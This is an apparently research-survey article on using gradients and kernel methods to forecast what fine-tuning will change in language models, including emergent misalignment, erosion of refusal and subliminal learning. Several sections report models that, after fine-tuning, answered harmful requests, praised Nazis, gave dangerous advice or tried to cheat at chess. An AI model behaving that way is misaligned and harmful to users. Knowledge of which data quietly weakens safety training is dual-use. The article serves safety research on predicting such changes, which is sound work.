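# Using gradients to predict what fine-tuning will change in a language model

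## Fine-tuning, gradients and the behaviours at stake

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on a smaller dataset, usually for one purpose. Companies use it to adapt a general language model to medical questions or to their own code, and model developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. It often changes more than intended. For example, a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions may answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. People usually discover these off-target changes, which affect prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning, only when they test the finished model.

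In principle, a warning about changes in behaviour could come before fine-tuning begins. Training updates the model's parameters by a known formula, and its inputs (the model, the data and the training settings) are available beforehand. Researchers have therefore tried to use them to predict which behaviours will change.

### One training step

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Its weights, written as θ, are the numbers that determine those probabilities. GPT-3, a model OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

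Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a prompt and a desired reply. The loss on a pair is −log p(reply | prompt; θ), where θ is the model's weights. It is large when the model gives the desired reply a low probability. The loss is a sum over the reply's tokens, in which a token with probability 0.1 adds 2.3 and a token with probability 0.9 adds 0.1. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) describes fine-tuning as finding the Δθ that minimises the total loss at θ + Δθ. This Δθ, the weights after training minus the weights before, is the fine-tuning update.

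The search goes in small steps. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. A training step moves every weight against its entry:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a model with only two weights, a gradient of (2, −0.5) and η = 0.01. The first weight falls by 0.02, the second rises by 0.005, and the loss drops by about 0.01 × (2² + 0.5²), or 0.04. The figure is approximate because the slope itself changes as the weights move. In practice the trainer computes each gradient on a batch of examples, repeats the step many times, and uses an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. One pass through the dataset is an epoch.

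The loss is computed only on prompts in the dataset. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a training step that improves its answers about cooking can also change its answers about explosives.

### Training only a low-rank update

Most weights sit in large matrices, and training all of them takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each matrix W as it is and training only an addition to it:

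W + ΔW = W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, with r much smaller than d or k. For an input x, the layer now returns Wx + BAx (Hu and colleagues also scale the second term by a constant). A compresses x to r numbers, and B maps those numbers to the d outputs. The added term can therefore change the layer's output in at most r independent directions, whatever the training data, and r is the rank of the update.

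A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model begins unchanged. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, so the first gradient step changes only B. After training, the user can add BA to W, and the finished model then runs no slower than the original.

GPT-3's layers are 12,288 wide, so one square matrix holds 12,288² weights, or about 151 million. At rank 4, B and A together hold 2 × 4 × 12,288 = 98,304 weights, 1,536 times fewer than the full matrix. On the tasks Hu and colleagues tried, even rank one or two could be enough for GPT-3.

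### Activations, and how far two models differ

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a text, so they change with the prompt, while the weights stay fixed. In the product Wx, W is a matrix of weights, and x and the result are activations. Several lines of research involve finding meaningful directions among the activations. The best known is the refusal direction, along which activations for requests the model refuses differ from those for requests it answers.

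Findings about activations do not necessarily apply to weights. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, after which it gave malicious or harmful answers 27.7% of the time. Removing a few directions associated with a reckless persona from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced that share to zero, but the model also no longer learned the narrow task. Removing the same directions from the weight gradient made no difference (26.6% against 26.7%).

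Researchers often compare a model before and after fine-tuning using the KL divergence between the two output distributions. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the first model and its probability under the second, taken over outputs sampled from the first. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and swapping the models generally changes it. KL divergence measures how much the outputs on a prompt drifted but not in which direction, so a model that became more cautious and one that became less cautious can have the same divergence from the original. For very small updates, the Fisher information (a matrix that measures how strongly the outputs react to small weight changes) gives a good approximation of the KL divergence.

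### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest safety training is supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that mixes harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, a dataset with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), the loss is α times the loss on refusals plus (1 − α) times the loss on helpful answers. A larger α makes the model safer but may make it less useful.

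Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies, a reward function scores them, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy. Preference optimization instead trains the model on pairs of a better and a worse reply. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared plain supervised training, supervised training with written reasoning, and preference optimization in three open models. It found that the training method, and not only the data, changed how the models computed a refusal internally, so the method matters for predicting how refusal will break.

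Refusal is not always the goal, either. OpenAI trained its o3 model to refuse, but *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 Thinking on "safe completions", which focus on whether the output is safe. Counting refusals alone would be a misleading way to judge such a model.

### Measuring harmful compliance

The usual measure is the harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. The experimenter puts a fixed list of harmful requests to the model and has a second model, the judge, label each reply. In the notation of Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, with H for the list of requests,

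ASR(θ) = (1/|H|) Σ 1[the judge labels the reply to x unsafe], summed over all x in H.

Qi and colleagues built a list of 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that scored 5. Other groups use different requests, judges and thresholds, so rates from different papers are rarely comparable.

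The measured rate varies even within one set-up. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. They used a benchmark of 440 requests whose judge agrees well but not perfectly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 81%). In the most extreme case, the rate ranged from 73% to 82%, partly because the replies were also sampled at random.

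Judges also make systematic errors. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions and found that some then answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless letters as unsafe. Scored against those labels, a method that correctly predicted "no harmful answers" would have been marked wrong.

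### Two findings that set the puzzle

In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, general collections of instructions and answers meant to make a model more useful. One epoch weakened refusal in both models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. The rate for Llama-2-7b-Chat, Meta's open model, rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict, but their experiments did not determine which explanation was right. On Llama-2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusal more with the same data.

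The second finding is that fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw can cause misbehaviour in unrelated contexts. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. Its measured rate depended on the questions. Nadaf cites 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

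A control experiment by Betley and colleagues makes the result hard to explain. They kept the insecure code but rewrote the users' messages to ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Models fine-tuned on this educational version showed no broad misalignment in the same tests. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), they still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. The replies were the same in both datasets, so a method that inspects only the replies cannot tell the datasets apart. A method that uses gradients at least can, because the loss on a reply depends on the prompt before it.

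Later work showed that the educational framing used as a control had only partly suppressed misalignment in GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the educational data and again found almost no misalignment with ordinary questions. When they gave the same questions a classroom framing like that of the training data, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, compared with a rate near zero for models trained on secure code. In GPT-4o, the educational data produced a rate of only 0.3%.

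The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested, at least for code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently, across two random seeds, in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They fine-tuned all the open models with LoRA at rank 32, so an update confined to few directions is enough to produce broad misalignment. Bad advice seems to be a stronger trigger than bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found more misalignment in GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance than on insecure code, and none after fine-tuning it on correct answers on the same topics.

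### What a prediction has to specify

A useful prediction names the behaviour and how to measure it. "This dataset will harm safety" is too vague to test. Gradient methods also need a behaviour score, a number that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a compliant answer, because a judge's yes-or-no verdict has no usable gradient. However, the score can change when the judged behaviour does not. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code raised a misalignment score more than the first step on educational code did. The judged answers after training did not show the same order, and if anything reversed it. Judges rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers misaligned for the insecure versions and 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational ones.

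An experiment by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, shows that predictions should state the direction and size of a change separately. They estimated, without training, how innocuous-looking data would shift the favourites that Qwen3-14B names, and then trained the model to check their estimates.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
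| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first prediction is good, the second gets the direction right but the size badly wrong, and the third gets the direction wrong. They also tried their method at a range of strengths and kept the best result. A forecaster with no trained model to compare against may not know which strength gives that result.

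*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a less demanding task, a yes-or-no prediction. Given a model, a dataset and a failure mode such as deception, the forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning will increase that failure significantly, and by more than harmless fine-tuning would. This happened in about 22% of cases in the paper's test set, so always answering "no" would be right about 78% of the time. Any accuracy figure for a forecast should be compared with that kind of baseline.

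### Forecast and attribution

A forecast uses only information available before training. An attribution starts from an observed change and traces it back to its causes, usually particular training examples. In an intermediate case, someone already has an update, perhaps a downloaded LoRA file, and wants to know its effects before running any tests.

| Task | What it needs | Earliest moment |
|---|---|---|
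| Forecast | Starting model, training data, training settings | Before training |
| Prediction from the update | Starting model, Δθ | After training, before any test |
| Attribution | Finished model, training data, the observed change | After testing |

Attribution is easier than prediction because it can use the finished model, but it still takes a lot of compute. Influence functions, for example, estimate how much one training example raised or lowered a behaviour score. Like the other usual methods, they start from the finished model and compute a gradient for every training example. *Traceprop* (2026) reports that this extra pass often takes more compute than the fine-tuning itself. *Traceprop* avoids the extra pass by recording gradients during training, but its result is still an attribution because the record exists only after training has happened.

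Attributions can also differ in what they measure. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list three things that an attribution must specify: the behaviour, the change made to a training example (such as removing it or giving it more weight), and the training process that would have followed that change. They calculated the effects exactly in a small image classifier and found that altering any one of the three could change how the examples ranked by influence, so two attributions can disagree without either being wrong.

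The same gradient formula can often be used both to forecast what fine-tuning will change and to attribute a change afterwards. A forecast evaluates the formula at the starting weights and uses nothing that depends on the outcome, while an attribution evaluates it at the finished weights. A successful attribution is weaker evidence than it looks, because whoever runs it already knows which behaviour changed and can choose the score to match. A forecaster has to choose the score before seeing the outcome, and also has to be right about which behaviours will not change.

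## Forecasting a change from the first gradient step

The simplest forecast needs two gradients, both taken at the starting weights. The first, g, is the gradient of the loss on the new training data. The second, h, is the gradient of a behaviour score. If training changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the effects of the individual weights add up:

change in score ≈ h·Δθ

The dot product h·Δθ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. A plain gradient-descent step has Δθ = −ηg, which gives the first-order forecast:

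change in score ≈ −η h·g

A step that lowers the training loss also lowers the score when h·g is positive, raises it when h·g is negative, and leaves it about the same when h·g is zero. Suppose the score is the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a compliant answer, η is 0.01 and h·g is 50. The forecast is that the score will fall by 0.5, which cuts the ratio of the two probabilities by about 39%. Computing this requires no training, only one pass over a sample of the training data and one over the test prompts.

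The forecast is linear in the step, so it leaves out the score's curvature, whose contribution grows with the square of the step. Halving the step halves the predicted change but cuts this error to about a quarter.

### The optimizer can reverse the sign

If a model has three weights, a training gradient g = (3, −1, 0) and a score gradient h = (1, 2, 0), then h·g = 3 − 2 = 1, and a gradient-descent step lowers the score by η. The score is twice as sensitive to the second weight as to the first, but the first weight moves three times as far, so its effect is larger.

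Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a close variant. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, after a correction for starting both averages at zero, they equal g and g². As Nadaf notes, each weight then moves by −η g/(|g| + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This movement is almost exactly −η times the sign of g. The size of each gradient entry no longer matters, so the first two weights now move equally far, and the score rises.

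| | Weight change | Score with h = (1, 2, 0) | Score with h = (0, 0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (−3η, +η, 0) | falls by η | no change |
| First Adam step | (−η, +η, 0) | rises by η | no change |

The behaviour in the last column depends heavily on the third weight. Neither optimizer changes that weight, so the behaviour does not change. The prediction applies only to this step, because the third entry of g may no longer be zero at the new weights.

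The forecast also depends on which weights are trained. The first step of a LoRA run changes only the matrix B, so the forecast needs the gradients for B. A forecast that uses gradients for the full weight matrices assumes an update that LoRA cannot make in that step.

### The tangent kernel

Applying the same calculation to pairs of inputs gives a table of how training on each one would affect the others. Let f(x) be a model's output on input x, for now a single number. The entry for inputs x and x′ is the dot product of the two output gradients:

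k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

This table is called the neural tangent kernel, or tangent kernel for short. Suppose the model's output on x′ is too low by e. One gradient step on x′ with learning rate η, using half the squared error as the loss, changes the output on x by about η k(x, x′) e. If η is 0.001, the error is 2 and the kernel entry is 50, the output on x rises by about 0.1. If the entry is zero, the output on x stays about the same, and if it is negative, the output falls.

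A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, so each entry of its kernel is a matrix. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) approximates the change in the log-probabilities after one step as the learning rate η times the kernel times an error, with an adjustment that keeps the probabilities summing to one. For each token, the error is its target value (1 for the token in the training reply, 0 for all others) minus the probability the model currently gives it. In reinforcement learning, the reward also scales each reply's contribution. The formula leaves out terms of order η² times the squared length of the gradient.

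Tomihari splits the kernel into two parts. One compares the model's final internal features for two contexts, and the other compares how those features respond to changes in the weights. The features are similar even for unrelated texts. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Tomihari proves that if no two feature vectors point in opposing directions, the first part of the kernel gives its largest boost to the trained token in every context, related or not. The step therefore causes some change on unrelated prompts, whatever the training data is about.

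### How close fine-tuning stays to a straight line

A kernel computed at the starting weights describes one step. It can describe a whole run only if it stays nearly constant as the weights change, a regime called "lazy" or linearized training. In 2018, Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide networks. Malladi and colleagues extended the theory to language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023). They proved that, under certain conditions, a pretrained transformer can behave this way when the fine-tuning task is given as a meaningful text prompt, though in some of their experiments the model did not.

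To keep a model in the linear regime, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values. With this penalty, the paper's upper limit on how far the weights can travel levels off instead of growing in proportion to training time. The penalty has to be stronger if the starting model is very wrong on the new data or its outputs are very sensitive to the weights, and can be weaker if gradients change slowly over a wide region around the starting point. The paper's limit on the gap between the real model and its linear version still grows with training time, and the proofs assume squared error and plain gradient descent.

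They then measured the gap in practice, using LoRA, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights. On a movie-review task with no penalty, the KL divergence between the predictions of the real model and the linear one was 0.54. That is the divergence between a classifier that is certain of a label and one that gives the same label a probability of 58%. The strongest penalty reduced the divergence to 0.32 but lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 89.3%. On a grammar task, the divergence was 0.21 without the penalty. These errors are large for forecasting a modest shift in behaviour. The distance the weights moved did not reliably predict the size of the error. On the movie reviews, a run with a very weak penalty moved the weights less than the run without one, yet ended slightly further from its linear version.

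Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also used the ratio between the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues to predict how well a model would learn a task. They needed only 32 training examples to compute it. When they trained the same set of weights on four datasets, a higher ratio generally went with lower accuracy. The pattern did not hold when they changed which weights to train. On one dataset of film reviews, the ratio ranged from under 10 to 5,899 while accuracy stayed at about 89.5%. This forecast covers only the task being trained and does not identify off-target changes.

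Larger models look much more linear, at least by the usual measure. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama and GPT-J models with up to 34 billion weights on text classification. LoRA changed Llama-3-8B's weights by about 0.12% of the size of the full model's weights. The first-order error was below 1% for LoRA in every model, and below 3% for versions of LoRA that store the base model at lower precision.

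Their method goes further than a single step. They compute each training example's output and gradient once, at the starting weights, and compress the gradient to a few hundred numbers. They then solve for the weight change that would minimise the loss if the outputs were exactly linear in the weights. Their estimated losses were within 5% of those from actual fine-tuning and took 105 times less computation.

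But Li and colleagues divide the first-order error by the whole output rather than by the change in it. If an output moves from 10.0 to 10.1, a forecast of no change is off by less than 1%. A forecast can therefore have a 1% error and still be useless for predicting the change, so we can't tell from this figure whether the method would predict a shift in refusal.

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, report small first-order errors on four models with 7 to 34 billion weights, ranging from about 0.07% in CodeLlama-34B to 1.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. They measure these errors on two tasks where they vary the examples in the prompt. For such tasks, they take gradients with respect to the prompt's numerical representation and keep the weights fixed, so the errors may be weak evidence about fine-tuning.

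Zhang and colleagues also found that linearity clearly failed in a two-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic. They fitted a linear formula to predict the model's performance from the groups of examples it trained on. Under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the curvature of the loss rose throughout training, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance fell to 0.01. With two optimizers that limit curvature, the correlation stayed fairly steady. This suggests that a linear forecast can become inaccurate during a run, though the evidence is indirect because the formula is linear in the data, not in the weights.

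### A test on emergent misalignment

Nadaf tested a first-step forecast on an off-target change, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the two datasets from the emergent misalignment experiments: insecure code, and the same code with an educational framing. The behaviour score compares two fixed answers to each question, one that a judge model rated misaligned and one that it rated aligned:

margin = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

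A rise in the margin means probability shifts towards the misaligned answer. Nadaf sampled both answers from the same three misaligned models and matched them roughly for length. If the aligned answers had come from the original model, any change in writing style could have looked like a change in alignment. The test set had 195 pairs of answers for 75 prompts, almost none of them about code. Nadaf treated all pairs for one prompt as a single cluster. Before fine-tuning, the margin averaged −79 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the model strongly preferred the aligned answers.

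For each dataset, Nadaf computed the loss gradient over 64 examples, kept only the signs, as a first Adam step would, and took the dot product with the gradient of each margin. A positive result predicts movement towards the misaligned answer. Billions of terms in the dot product nearly cancel, leaving a small remainder. Nadaf used single precision because the rounding errors of the lower-precision formats common in training would be larger than this remainder.

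The step on insecure code raised the margin more than the step on educational code did for 69% of the 75 prompts. The average difference was 1.3 million nats per unit step, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 1.9 million. The number is large because a unit step moves each of about ten billion weights by 1, while a real step moves them by something like 0.00001. A permutation test gave a p-value of about 0.0001, the lowest the test could return. The prompts' framing alone changed the direction of the first step.

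Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on each dataset with three random seeds and measured the margins at six points up to step 375, the end of one epoch. Across prompts, the forecast correlated with the measured change at 0.77 to 0.80.

| Step | Insecure code: correlation | Insecure code: mean rise (nats) | Educational code: correlation | Educational code: mean rise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 37.4 | 0.77 | 34.5 |
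| 100 | 0.79 | 38.7 | 0.78 | 34.8 |
| 375 | 0.79 | 39.5 | 0.78 | 35.0 |

A correlation of 0.8 accounts for about 64% of the variation between prompts, which is a strong result for a calculation that involves no training. Forecasting the change at the end of training is not much harder than forecasting it at step 20, because about 95% of the final rise on insecure code and 98% on educational code had happened by then.

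The forecast predicts which prompts will move more than others, but not by how many nats. Nadaf converted the forecast to nats by fitting a line to the measured movements, which a forecaster would not have. Taken literally, the forecast implies that the first step on insecure code, at the runs' learning rate of 0.00001, would raise the average margin by about 178 nats, more than four times the measured rise over the whole epoch. Part of the mismatch may arise because the forecast assumes a step on all ten billion or so weights, while the runs trained only rank-32 LoRA matrices.

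### What the correlation leaves unexplained

The forecast mostly captures how easily any training moves each prompt's margin. Across the 75 prompts, the readings for insecure and educational code correlate at 0.99, and the forecast from one dataset predicts the movement caused by the other nearly as well. The difference between the datasets is about 7% of the effect they share. Such a forecast could help someone choose which prompts to monitor, but judging whether a dataset is safe requires isolating that difference.

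Comparisons with other kinds of data make the problem plainer. Nadaf measured the cosine similarity between the margin gradient and several possible weight changes:

| Source of the weight change | Mean cosine with the margin gradient |
|---|---|
| First step, insecure code with prompts and replies mismatched | 0.0317 |
| First step, harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| First step, insecure code | 0.0194 |
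| First step, secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step, educational code | 0.0179 |
| Finished updates of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Two random directions among ten billion weights typically have a cosine of around 0.00001. A value of 0.02 is about 2,000 times that, so the steps on real text do have something in common with the margin gradient. But the cosine doesn't track how harmful the data is. A forecaster who ranked the datasets by cosine would have rated harmless chat more dangerous than insecure code, and a scrambled version of the insecure code more dangerous than either. Nadaf does not establish what the shared component is. The comparison that isolates the framing works only because the two datasets have the same replies, and a developer vetting a new dataset will rarely have a second dataset with the same replies to subtract.

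If anything, the judged answers reversed the predicted order, with every seed and at both step 180 and step 375. The uncertainty is large (for one insecure run the 95% interval was 0% to 15%), so the reversal may not be real. The margins suggest why the judged answers changed so little. The average margin started at −79 nats and rose by 40, leaving it far below zero, so on a typical prompt the model still strongly preferred the aligned answer.

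Nadaf also used the first gradient step to assess a possible remedy, adding a framing that makes the bad behaviour unsurprising. Compared with adding a scrambled text of the same length, this lowered the predicted rise in the margin by about 1.5 million nats per unit step. Nadaf did not train models to check this prediction.

### Comparing the gradients of two datasets

Comparing the training gradients with each other, without a behaviour score, takes less compute. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, did this for insecure and educational code in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Giordani computed each example's gradient with respect to only the final attention projection weights, subtracted the mean gradient, and took the cosine similarity of every pair. Gradients were often similar for examples from the same dataset, and often perpendicular or opposed for examples from different datasets.

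Giordani concludes that the two framings send opposing learning signals, and that insecure code erodes earlier alignment training. The comparison supports a difference between the datasets. It gives weaker support for opposition, because subtracting a mean taken over both datasets can make their gradients look opposed. Suppose the typical gradients are (10, 1) for one dataset and (10, −1) for the other. Their cosine is 0.98, so a step on either would do nearly the same thing. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. An optimizer uses the gradients before the subtraction. Nadaf's readings, which involve no such subtraction, are consistent with a large common part and a small difference, although they come from another model.

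Even without the subtraction, similarity between two training gradients would not show which behaviour will change, so a forecast needs h. Two datasets can push the weights in different directions that have the same effect on refusal, or in similar directions that differ in the one component refusal depends on.

Cosine similarity also discards the size of the step. Raising the learning rate tenfold makes the predicted change ten times larger but leaves the cosine the same. The cosine of the raw gradients doesn't account for the optimizer either. In the three-weight example, g and h have a cosine of 0.14, which correctly implies that the score falls under gradient descent, but under Adam the score rises.

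A forecast from the first step also leaves out every later step. The three misaligned models in Nadaf's comparison had learned from bad medical, financial and sports advice. The cosines between their total weight changes and the margin gradient were five to seven times smaller than the cosine for the first step on insecure code, and smaller than the one for a first step on harmless chat. The comparison is not exact because the subjects differ. But these were the models that had become broadly misaligned, and their weight changes were mostly in directions other than that of the margin gradient at the starting weights.

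## Why a small update changes answers on unrelated prompts

A fine-tuning dataset may have a few hundred examples, while the model has billions of weights, so many different updates would fit those examples. Some of them would leave nearly all other answers unchanged, but nothing steers gradient descent towards those updates. It moves the weights only along the gradients of the training examples, and if other prompts are sensitive to the same directions, their answers change too. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues proved a lower limit on the off-target change this causes in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*.

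### The overlap theorem

Suppose a model returns a single number f(x) for each input x. The gradients of f at the m fine-tuning examples form the rows of a matrix J. Any weight change that plain gradient descent can make in one step from the starting weights is a sum of multiples of these rows. Awasthi and colleagues call the set of all such sums the fine-tuning tangent space. It has at most m dimensions, one for each example.

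For a prompt x whose answer should stay the same, the first-order prediction of how a weight change v affects the output f(x) is ∇f(x)ᵀv. The average square of this predicted change over all such prompts is vᵀKv, where K is the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ. K is built from the same gradients as the tangent kernel, but it has a row and a column for each weight instead of each input.

The overlap, γ, measures how strongly the fine-tuning directions affect the evaluation prompts. γ² is the smallest value of vᵀKv over all unit vectors v in the tangent space, which is the smallest eigenvalue of K restricted to that space. If γ is above zero, every direction open to fine-tuning changes some of the evaluation answers.

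The proof is short when the outputs are exactly linear in the weights. Let r be the list of output changes that the fine-tuning examples require.

1. Fitting the examples means JΔθ = r. J cannot lengthen a vector by more than a factor σ, its largest singular value, so the update has a length of at least ‖r‖/σ.
2. Every gradient-descent step is a sum of multiples of J's rows, so Δθ stays in the tangent space.
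3. Within that space, an update of length ‖Δθ‖ causes a mean squared change of at least γ²‖Δθ‖² on the evaluation prompts.

Together these give

mean squared off-target change ≥ γ²‖r‖²/σ²

In a real network, the gradients change as the weights move, so the update partly leaves the original tangent space. This error and the one from curvature grow with the square of the required change, while the main effect grows in proportion to it. The main effect is therefore larger than these errors when the required change is small enough. Awasthi and colleagues prove a bound of the same form with a smaller constant.

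### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights and is fine-tuned on one example, where the gradient of the output is (3, 4) and the output must rise by 5. The tangent space is the line through the origin and (3, 4). Gradient descent moves the weights along this line and stops at Δθ = (0.6, 0.8), where the output has risen by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. This update has length 1 and is the shortest that fits the example.

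| Gradients of two evaluation prompts | γ² | Changes in output | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.5 |
| (4, −3) and (−8, 6) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

For the first pair, the bound is 0.5 × 5²/5² = 0.5, which equals the actual change. The second pair has longer gradients, so its outputs are more sensitive to weight changes in general. But those gradients are perpendicular to this update, so the outputs do not change.

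### Why a small update is no protection

Common precautions, such as a low learning rate, early stopping or a penalty on weight changes, keep the weights close to where they started. In the example, a penalty of the right strength would halve the update to (0.3, 0.4) without changing its direction. The off-target changes would halve, but so would the intended one, from 5 to 2.5.

The length of an update is also a poor guide to its effect. If every gradient in the example were ten times longer, fitting would take an update of only (0.06, 0.08), and the off-target changes would still be 0.6 and 0.8. A small fine-tuning update can have noticeable effects because it follows gradients, which point in directions to which the outputs are sensitive. A random update of the same length might do nothing noticeable, because it would mostly miss those directions.

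Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear regression and on a small network with one attention layer. Each model first learned to predict labels for two populations of artificial inputs, A and B. They then changed the labels of a few examples from A, fine-tuned on those examples, and measured how much the outputs on B changed. When they penalized changes to the attention network's weights, the weights moved much less, but the outputs on B still changed a lot if the overlap between A and B was large.

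In the main experiment, each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces shared between zero and six dimensions. With 32 fine-tuning examples, increasing the overlap from zero to six dimensions raised the mean squared change on B from 0.003 to 0.156 in the linear model and from 0.006 to 0.149 in the attention network.

They also gave A and B the same centre but spread B out more widely. The change on B grew as B's inputs moved further from A's, so distance between inputs is a poor guide to which answers will change. This result is almost automatic for the linear model, because the gradient of its output is the input itself, and an input twice as long changes twice as much. Shared directions among the inputs mattered in the main experiment, so the tests do not rule out every kind of input similarity. In a deep network, though, the gradients also depend on what earlier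 training did to the weights, and two prompts with nothing visibly in common can have overlapping gradients.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, neither of which is usual for language models. It also assumes few examples. Each new example can add a dimension to the tangent space, and the smallest eigenvalue over a larger space can only stay the same or fall, so the guarantee weakens as the dataset grows. This problem is worse for language models because they have so many outputs. A single 100-token reply from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 could add as many as ten million dimensions.

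A γ near zero does not show that fine-tuning is safe, because one harmless direction in the tangent space is enough to bring γ to zero, and the actual update may lie mostly along other directions. The bound, like KL divergence, also concerns only the amount of change, not its direction. Awasthi and colleagues offer overlap as a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment but did not test it on a language model.

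### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is striking evidence that unrelated-looking data can change a language model's behaviour. They gave a model, the teacher, a system prompt such as "You love owls" and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any reply that contained something other than numbers. Then they fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining lists, and it came to prefer owls.

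In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. A student trained with rank-1 LoRA named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they trained all the weights.

More worrying traits can also pass through numbers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. Another student, whose teacher cheated at chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. These students learned from their teachers' probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the sampled numbers alone.

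### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a student imitating a teacher moves towards it, whatever the inputs, if both start from the same weights and the steps are small. For a model with one output, the argument takes two lines. Let Δ_T be the teacher's movement away from the shared start. On an input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about ∇f(x)·Δ_T. A gradient step that reduces half the squared difference moves the student by

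Δ_S = η (∇f(x)·Δ_T) ∇f(x)

and the dot product of the two movements is

Δ_S·Δ_T = η (∇f(x)·Δ_T)²

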